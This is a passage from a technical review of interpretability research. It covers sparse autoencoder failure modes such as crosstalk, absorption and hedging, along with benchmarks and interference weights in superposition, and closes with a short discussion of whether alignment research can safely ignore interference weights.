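where rᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, bᵢ is a bias and σ is an activation function. A ReLU SAE uses a ReLU, a JumpReLU SAE sets anything below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest readings. In each case, the encoder takes one dot product per latent and then decides which latents are active. Vompa compares this to an iterative method that stops before making any corrections.

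Suppose features 1 and 2 have orthogonal directions and are both active with value one. Feature 3 is absent, but its direction overlaps each of theirs by 0.6:

u₁ = (1, 0, 0), u₂ = (0, 1, 0), u₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53)

The stream is x = (1, 1, 0), and the matched readings are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, so feature 3 has the highest reading even though it is absent. A TopK SAE with two active latents would select feature 3 and one of the others. Raising feature 3's threshold above 1.2 would prevent the false activation, but the SAE would then miss feature 3 when it was active alone with value one.

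A decoder that fits all three values together avoids the error. It looks for values that satisfy z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + z₃u₃ = x. Taking the dot product of both sides with each direction in turn gives three equations:

z₁ + 0.6z₃ = 1

z₂ + 0.6z₃ = 1

0.6z₁ + 0.6z₂ + z₃ = 1.2

The first two equations give z₁ = z₂ = 1 − 0.6z₃. Substituting this into the third gives 1.2 + 0.28z₃ = 1.2, so z₃ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ = 1, which means that feature 3's reading came entirely from crosstalk.

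When there are more features than dimensions, the decoding method must also favour sparse solutions, as ℓ1 minimisation does. The usual algorithms repeatedly calculate the part of x that the current values don't explain, adjust all the values to reduce it, and shrink them slightly towards zero. The table follows the example from initial values of zero, with a step size of one half and no shrinking.

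| Steps | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In this example, an encoder direction along (0, 0, 1) would also read feature 3 without crosstalk. When there are more features than dimensions, however, no set of encoder directions can do this for every feature. Joint fitting can also fail in that case, as ℓ1 minimisation did for some inputs with three directions in a plane.

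### When the data do not determine the directions

Joint fitting also needs the right directions, which an SAE has to learn. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish two identifiability questions: whether the activations determine the feature values when the directions are known, and whether they determine the directions themselves.

Activations alone may not determine which features a model represents. If the columns of a matrix U are the feature directions and z contains the feature values, the activations are x = Uz. For any invertible matrix M, the directions UM and the values M⁻¹z produce the same activations. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many nonzero entries, but only if the features occur in enough different combinations. If two features always occur together with equal values, the activations contain only the sum of their directions,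 and no amount of data can show whether the model represents one feature or two.

Proofs that the directions are identifiable assume sparse and varied data. They don't guarantee that training will find those directions, and finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in general.

### Absorption, splitting and hedging

The training objective can reward the wrong latents even when the data determine the right ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies features that form a hierarchy, such as "starts with S" and "short". Both features are active whenever the token is "short". The SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving the general latent off for that word. In this failure, called absorption, a latent that seems to track a general feature stays off in particular cases because a more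 specific latent already includes that feature's direction.

If two orthogonal features each have value one and each has its own latent, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the sum of their directions, scaled to length one, gives an equally good reconstruction with a value of √2, or about 1.41, which makes the penalty 29% lower.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 turned off whenever feature 1 was active, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 included both features. Since the features were orthogonal, crosstalk can't have caused this.

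They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent identified tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not respond to "short", while a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with a probe for the letter S was only about a fifth of the general latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Turning off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, which is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed information.

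Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds trained outside the study, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The study's measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

Splitting occurs when a larger SAE uses several latents for a feature that a smaller SAE would represent with one. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". A classifier using both identified the letter noticeably better than one using either alone. Both latents are accurate, so splitting is a problem mainly for someone who finds one and assumes it represents the whole feature.

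An SAE with too few latents can mix correlated features in one latent, which researchers call hedging. Suppose feature 2 is active in half of the cases where feature 1 is active, and never otherwise. Their directions, u₁ and u₂, are orthogonal unit vectors, each feature has value 1 when active, and the SAE has only one latent for both. If that latent points along u₁, the average squared error when feature 1 is active is 0.5. The best single direction is 0.85u₁ + 0.53u₂, which reduces the error to 0.19. But the latent then responds more strongly when feature 2 is active, and it would also respond if feature 2 appeared alone in new data.

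In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured this kind of effect by training SAEs on artificial activations that had four times as many features as the SAEs had latents. When the features were more strongly correlated, the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents were slightly less accurate as feature detectors. This fits hedging, though it is less direct evidence than the "short" example because it averages over thousands of latents.

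### Tests with known features

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Their directions are nearly random, some features are much more common than others, and most belong to hierarchies. If the active features all had equal values, typical crosstalk would be about 0.21 of the signal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction it matched best.

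The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations with several nested subsets of their latents. They reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

The probes are also linear readouts, so crosstalk that no linear readout can remove accounts for little of the SAEs' error, and most of the gap must come from what the SAEs learned. Crosstalk mattered more for weak activations. When the features' values varied more, the SAEs learned the directions better but detected the features less well, because low values were hard to distinguish from interference.

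*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at once. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right average number active. The table shows how many features had a latent with a closely matching direction.

| SAE | All features equally common | Some features much more common |
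|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The SAEs in the second row still explained about 67% of the variance in the first setting and 71% in the second. In the second setting, almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

Typical crosstalk in this test is about 0.45, and Donoho and Tanner's formula gives a limit of about 14 active features for ℓ1 minimisation. So even a decoder that knew every direction would usually fail to recover the exact values. The TopK SAE still learned nearly all the directions in the first setting, so an SAE can have an almost perfect dictionary even when single inputs are hard to decode.

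### Near-random directions that score well

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they judge its SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs learned directions to score well on these measures. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which some directions stayed at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of active latents over a batch of inputs.

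| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only the latents most closely related to a concept, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each latent and predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near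 its random starting values.

The paper describes the restricted versions as matching fully trained SAEs, but no single version does so on every measure. Across three model layers and two kinds of SAE, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing. Training helps, although an SAE with random directions can achieve much of the same score. With tens of thousands of latents, some will be related to almost any concept by chance.

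The version near its random start also had a lot of room to learn. Its decoder directions needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to its start. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. When the required similarity was raised to 0.95, which limits the similarity with an orthogonal direction to about 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and variance explained to 0.69. High scores are therefore possible with directions that match the features only loosely, but this doesn't show that fully trained SAEs have equally poor directions.

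*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the known features of SynthSAEBench for a similar check. Its comparison includes a perfect SAE, with the true directions and values of 4,096 features, and SAEs with randomised weights or shuffled decoder directions. A benchmark that measures feature recovery should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

### Failures on new combinations

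Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate encoder errors from dictionary errors. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in their training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. They compared each SAE's encoder with a solver that used the same SAE's decoder directions but fitted the feature values for each input from scratch.

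For most SAEs, the change made little difference. The average correlation between recovered and true values was between 0.15 and 0.4 with either method. A classical algorithm that learned its own directions and solved each input separately reached 0.75–0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, since a solver can't compensate for directions that are badly wrong. The classical algorithm's correlation also fell to about 0.3 in larger tests with 10,000 features, while a solver given the true directions worked at every size.

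More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active at once, the classical algorithm's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

TopK is an exception to the conclusion about dictionaries. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, yet only 49% of its active latents were correct. Crosstalk could explain most of these errors. By a rough calculation, choosing the ten largest matched readings in this test would be right only about 55% of the time, even with perfect directions. When a solver replaced the encoder but kept the TopK SAE's directions, the correlation reached 0.87 on the new combinations. The encoder therefore matters a good deal once the dictionary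 is nearly right. It is unclear whether this applies to larger dictionaries, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues report in one place that TopK's directions stay accurate with 5,000 features and in another that they don't.

Giving an SAE's encoder more capacity does not by itself prevent misattribution. In a small test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with three features in two dimensions, a higher-capacity encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but mapped every example of a new combination to features that had occurred together in training. A solver that starts afresh on each input does not carry over these associations from training.

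### Encoders that iterate

Some SAEs build part of this solving process into the encoder. Matching pursuit, like the best decoders for hyperdimensional sums, subtracts the contribution of the latent with the largest reading, then repeats the step on the remainder. This prevents the same part of the activation from being attributed to two similar latents.

However, it can't undo an early mistake. In the three-feature example, it first selects feature 3 and subtracts 1.2 times its direction. Features 1 and 2 then get only 0.28 each, and later steps never correct feature 3.

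Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, starts with the output of a TopK encoder and revises it repeatedly. Each step uses the unexplained part of x to adjust all the values, then keeps the largest ones. The step sizes are learned. Revision can still give the wrong answer. In the same example, basic iterative hard thresholding with two active latents converges to 0.94 for feature 3 and 0.44 for one of the others.

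Vompa compared these encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents. The table shows how much each model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

| Encoder | Increase in loss, CLIP | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.023 | 0.125 |
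| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 iterations | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both methods at least roughly halved the damage. On Qwen3-4B, IHT-SAE made it worse with 8 or 16 iterations, while matching pursuit reduced it by more than half. Vompa attributes the difference to a few latents in the language model that have extremely large values, which matching pursuit can subtract before it looks for smaller ones. Every encoder explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so that measure could not be used to tell them apart.

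A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit explained the most variance of the five kinds of SAE, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, matching pursuit explained more of the variance while the other SAEs explained less, even though its directions and detection accuracy got worse. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, so more wrong latents could happen to fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed.

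Iterative encoding also leaves the training objective unchanged. Even when the encoder finds the best sparse reconstruction for every input, a latent for "short" that includes "starts with S" still lets the autoencoder represent the word with one fewer active latent.

A solver can help check a suspicious activation in an existing SAE by refitting the latent values for that input using the SAE's own decoder directions. If the latent turns off and the reconstruction is at least as good, encoder crosstalk is a likely cause of the activation. If the latent stays on, the feature may be present, but the latent's direction could also be wrong.

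## Spurious connections in a one-layer language model

Even with a perfect list of a model's features, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. A feature in one layer can influence a feature in a later layer through the residual stream, and the strength of this direct connection is called a virtual weight:

Vᵢⱼ = rᵢ·uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the direction the earlier feature writes to the stream, and rᵢ is the later feature's readout direction. The crosstalk equation contains the same dot products, so a table of virtual weights mixes the connections a model needs with every possible source of crosstalk.

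Suppose a later feature should respond equally to 10 of a million earlier features, which have random directions at d = 4,096. If it reads along the sum of those 10 directions, its virtual weight from each of the 10 is about 1. Its virtual weight from any other feature is the sum of 10 random overlaps, typically √(10/4,096), or about 0.05. If the later feature also needs an eleventh connection of strength 0.1, about 43,000 accidental connections will be larger in magnitude. The table of virtual weights contains all of them, but at most a few dozen affect the reading on any one token, because the other earlier features are inactive.

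The same problem affects the weight matrices inside a layer. Chris Olah called it weight superposition in Anthropic's May 2023 research notes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that trained networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. Olah considered how the larger network's "ideal" weights would fit into the smaller one. In the simplest version, the matrix is a sum with one term for each ideal connection. The interference between two connections is then the overlap of their source directions multiplied by the overlap of their target directions.

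For random directions at d = 4,096, this product is typically 1/4,096 for two connections with no feature in common, and 1/64 for two that share a source or a target. A matrix stores all its connections permanently, like the counters in Kanerva's memory, so the interference depends on the total number stored. With a million connections of strength 1 spread over many features, the interference in any one virtual weight is typically √1,000,000/4,096, or about 0.24.

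### A toy model with known connections

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this effect by treating the original toy model as a very simple circuit. The network copies each of 100 features to its own output through 20 dimensions. Ideally, its 10,000 virtual weights would be one on the diagonal, where each feature connects to its own output, and zero elsewhere. But if every diagonal entry is one, the other 9,900 must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2, by the argument behind the Welch bound.

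There are two ways to define the interference in such a table:

- Interference is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, which a network without the bottleneck would learn.
- An interference weight is one that the network could lose without any increase in its loss.

If a weight should be 1 but is only 0.7, the first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference. The second counts the whole weight as real, because removing it would make the network worse.

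Olah and colleagues trained the network twice, with different starting weights and data samples. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not. This suggests that comparing training runs could help identify interference in language models, but it may not work well when features are correlated. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, correlated inputs made the accidental overlaps similar across small classifiers.

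Correlations can also make interference weights larger. In another version of the toy model, features came from two groups that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Reducing a weight between two features that never occur together does little to lower the training loss, so some of the largest weights in the table may have no effect on real data.

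In the first toy model, one could find the real weights by looking for large ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where each output depends on a few inputs through connections of different strengths. In this version, real and interference weights overlapped in size.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reproduced the harder model, except that they kept the weights leading into the bottleneck fixed. They trained a method to rank all the virtual weights so that the network would work as well as possible using only the highest-ranked ones, wherever the cutoff fell. Keeping a well-chosen subset gave a lower loss than keeping every weight, which is direct evidence that some of the removed weights were harmful.

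Arora and colleagues also point out that testing weights one at a time can miss their joint effects. For example, suppose two features always occur together with equal values and have virtual weights of 0.3 and −0.3 to the same output. Removing either weight changes the output, but removing both does not.

The idea that ideal weights add up may also be wrong. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions of one dimension. Adding a separate term for each feature would give a weight of 2 + 2 = 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both. Olah and colleagues suspect that features often share weights in this way, which would be a problem for compressed sensing and for methods that split a model's weights into a sum of components. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether those methods can separate interference from intended connections.

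### Expanding a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, four attention heads and a residual stream of width 256. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't rescale the residual stream, so each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

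The MLP's neurons respond to mixtures of features, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. This one has 4,096 features, and a correction term cancels its errors, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original.

The table shows the virtual weights in the expanded model, where an input is either a token or a position.

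| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Input directly to transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Input through an attention head to next-token score | 83.9 million |
| Input through an attention head to transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, determining attention | 104.9 million |

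There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model, so training can't set each one separately. For example, the direct connections from tokens to next-token scores include 16.8 million virtual weights, but only 2.1 million parameters determine them. These connections are especially useful for studying interference because both ends are known tokens, so a poor dictionary of features can't be the cause of the interference.

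### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of token j, it is

½w² · E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activity of the source, pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. The result is in nats, the unit of the model's loss.

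A large weight can have very little effect on the prediction if it raises the score of a very unlikely token. Suppose a source token makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens and has a weight of 2 to some next token. If the model usually gives that next token a probability of 20%, the weight's effectiveness is 0.00032 nats. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the effectiveness is 0.00000002 nats, which is 16,000 times smaller.

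*Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is

E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·c]

where c is 1 if token j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. The first term is the benefit to all the other tokens when token j's score falls, so it is negative for a positive weight. The second is the cost when token j was the right answer. A helpful weight has a positive total, and a harmful one has a negative total.

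Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Measuring effectiveness takes much more computation for weights that don't lead directly to the next-token scores, so they measured it only for selected examples and random samples.

### From "IN" to "utions"

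The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" through attention and "ATION" through the MLP. But all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. In the formula for helpfulness, c is therefore always 0 and the total must be negative, so the weight can only increase the training loss. It does little harm, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

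If training could adjust this weight separately, every occurrence of "IN" would lower it. Its large size must therefore come mainly from updates for other token pairs, which share the same parameters, unless it was already there in the random starting values. This makes the weight good evidence of crosstalk, but it doesn't show that the overlap is accidental, since "IN" may share a direction with related tokens that actually come before "utions".

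Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capital letters.

### Helpful and harmful weights at every size

Raw virtual weights are sometimes easy to interpret. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful ones that lead to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

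Weights can also be misleading in combination, as in a feature that responds to new lines in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but each position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, so position has little net effect. The weights that have the most effect are the strong negative ones from spaces and a weak positive one from new lines. Attention provides the information that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to spaces.

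Turner and colleagues then measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. They found no such consistent gap when they ranked the weights by size.

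This pattern makes sense because training puts more pressure on a harmful weight when that weight changes more predictions. The pattern also means that a weight with middling effectiveness could be either part of a real circuit or interference.

### Removing the least effective weights

The researchers removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and tested the model on new text.

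| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, and an increase of 0.07 means about 7% less. For comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage. Performance was much worse when only the most effective 1% of the weights were left, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

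Most virtual weights are therefore unnecessary for predicting ordinary text, but the tens of millions that remain are too many to interpret one by one. A better measure of importance might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were tiny, but tens of percent of the sample had a statistically significant helpful effect.

The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. This is possible because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights.

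The sample also gives a rough estimate of the harm from interference. The helpful effects total about 13 times the harmful ones. Scaled up to all 331 million weights, the harmful effects total about 0.5 nats. Removing every harmful weight might not lower the loss by this amount, because the effects of separate removals don't simply add up, and random measurement error makes some neutral weights look harmful.

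### A tiny model and an imperfect basis

Some of the harmful weights could be due to incomplete training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. Training the direct connections between tokens without the 256-dimensional bottleneck would help show which harmful weights disappear when it is removed. Comparing models of different widths would also help. Two random directions typically overlap by 0.06 at d = 256 and 0.016 at d = 4,096, but larger models also have many more features, so their share of unnecessary weights could be higher or lower.

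The choice of features affects the count too. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. Listing these connections token by token takes a million weights. Routing them through an intermediate feature for "the word has ended" takes only 2,000. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better basis would make the model much sparser. Some of their transcoder's features still combine several meanings, and the attention heads probably do as well.

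Measuring every virtual weight in a large model would be impractical, because a dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion pairs. Researchers therefore use measures that take less computation, such as multiplying each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation when the target is active. This removes connections between features that are never active together, so it also misses cases where one feature consistently switches another off.

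In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether this measure helps predict the effects of steering. They collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one feature that changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the right feature's average rank was 0.446 when Claude saw the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the features' strongest weighted connections. The improvement is modest and the test was small, but the result suggests that virtual weights contain useful information in larger models too.

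Another approach is to make the connections sparse during training. In *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Drori trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M together with a mask that switches off most of the virtual weights between them. Many of the connections looked interpretable, but a typical feature in the run examined still had about 100 connections. Many features never became active, so Drori regards the results as ambiguous.

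*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the idea to the language model itself by keeping most of its weights at zero. The circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Turner and colleagues caution that sparser weights make models less capable, and that a replication found some of the small circuits unfaithful to what the model computes.

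### Can alignment research ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may matter much less for alignment than real ones. Training produces real weights because they improve the model's predictions, so a harmful strategy learned in training should depend on the real weights. Interference weights are by-products of limited space. If researchers could ignore them, they could understand a whole model from its weights much more easily. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced by the argument and call for serious scrutiny of it.

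The main reason for doubt is that effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text. A weight between two features that never occur together in that text has no measured effect, but it could matter when an input activates both. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that attackers can create such inputs. Steering can also produce unusual combinations of features, as can using a model in ways that differ from its training.

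Averages can hide rare failures on ordinary text as well. An average increase in loss of 0.011 nats could be a small change on every token, or an increase of 11 nats on 1 token in 1,000. Neither Anthropic study tested whether interference weights contribute to harmful behaviour. Ignoring these weights seems reasonable for finding out what a model has learned to do, but it is risky for showing that the model will never do something.
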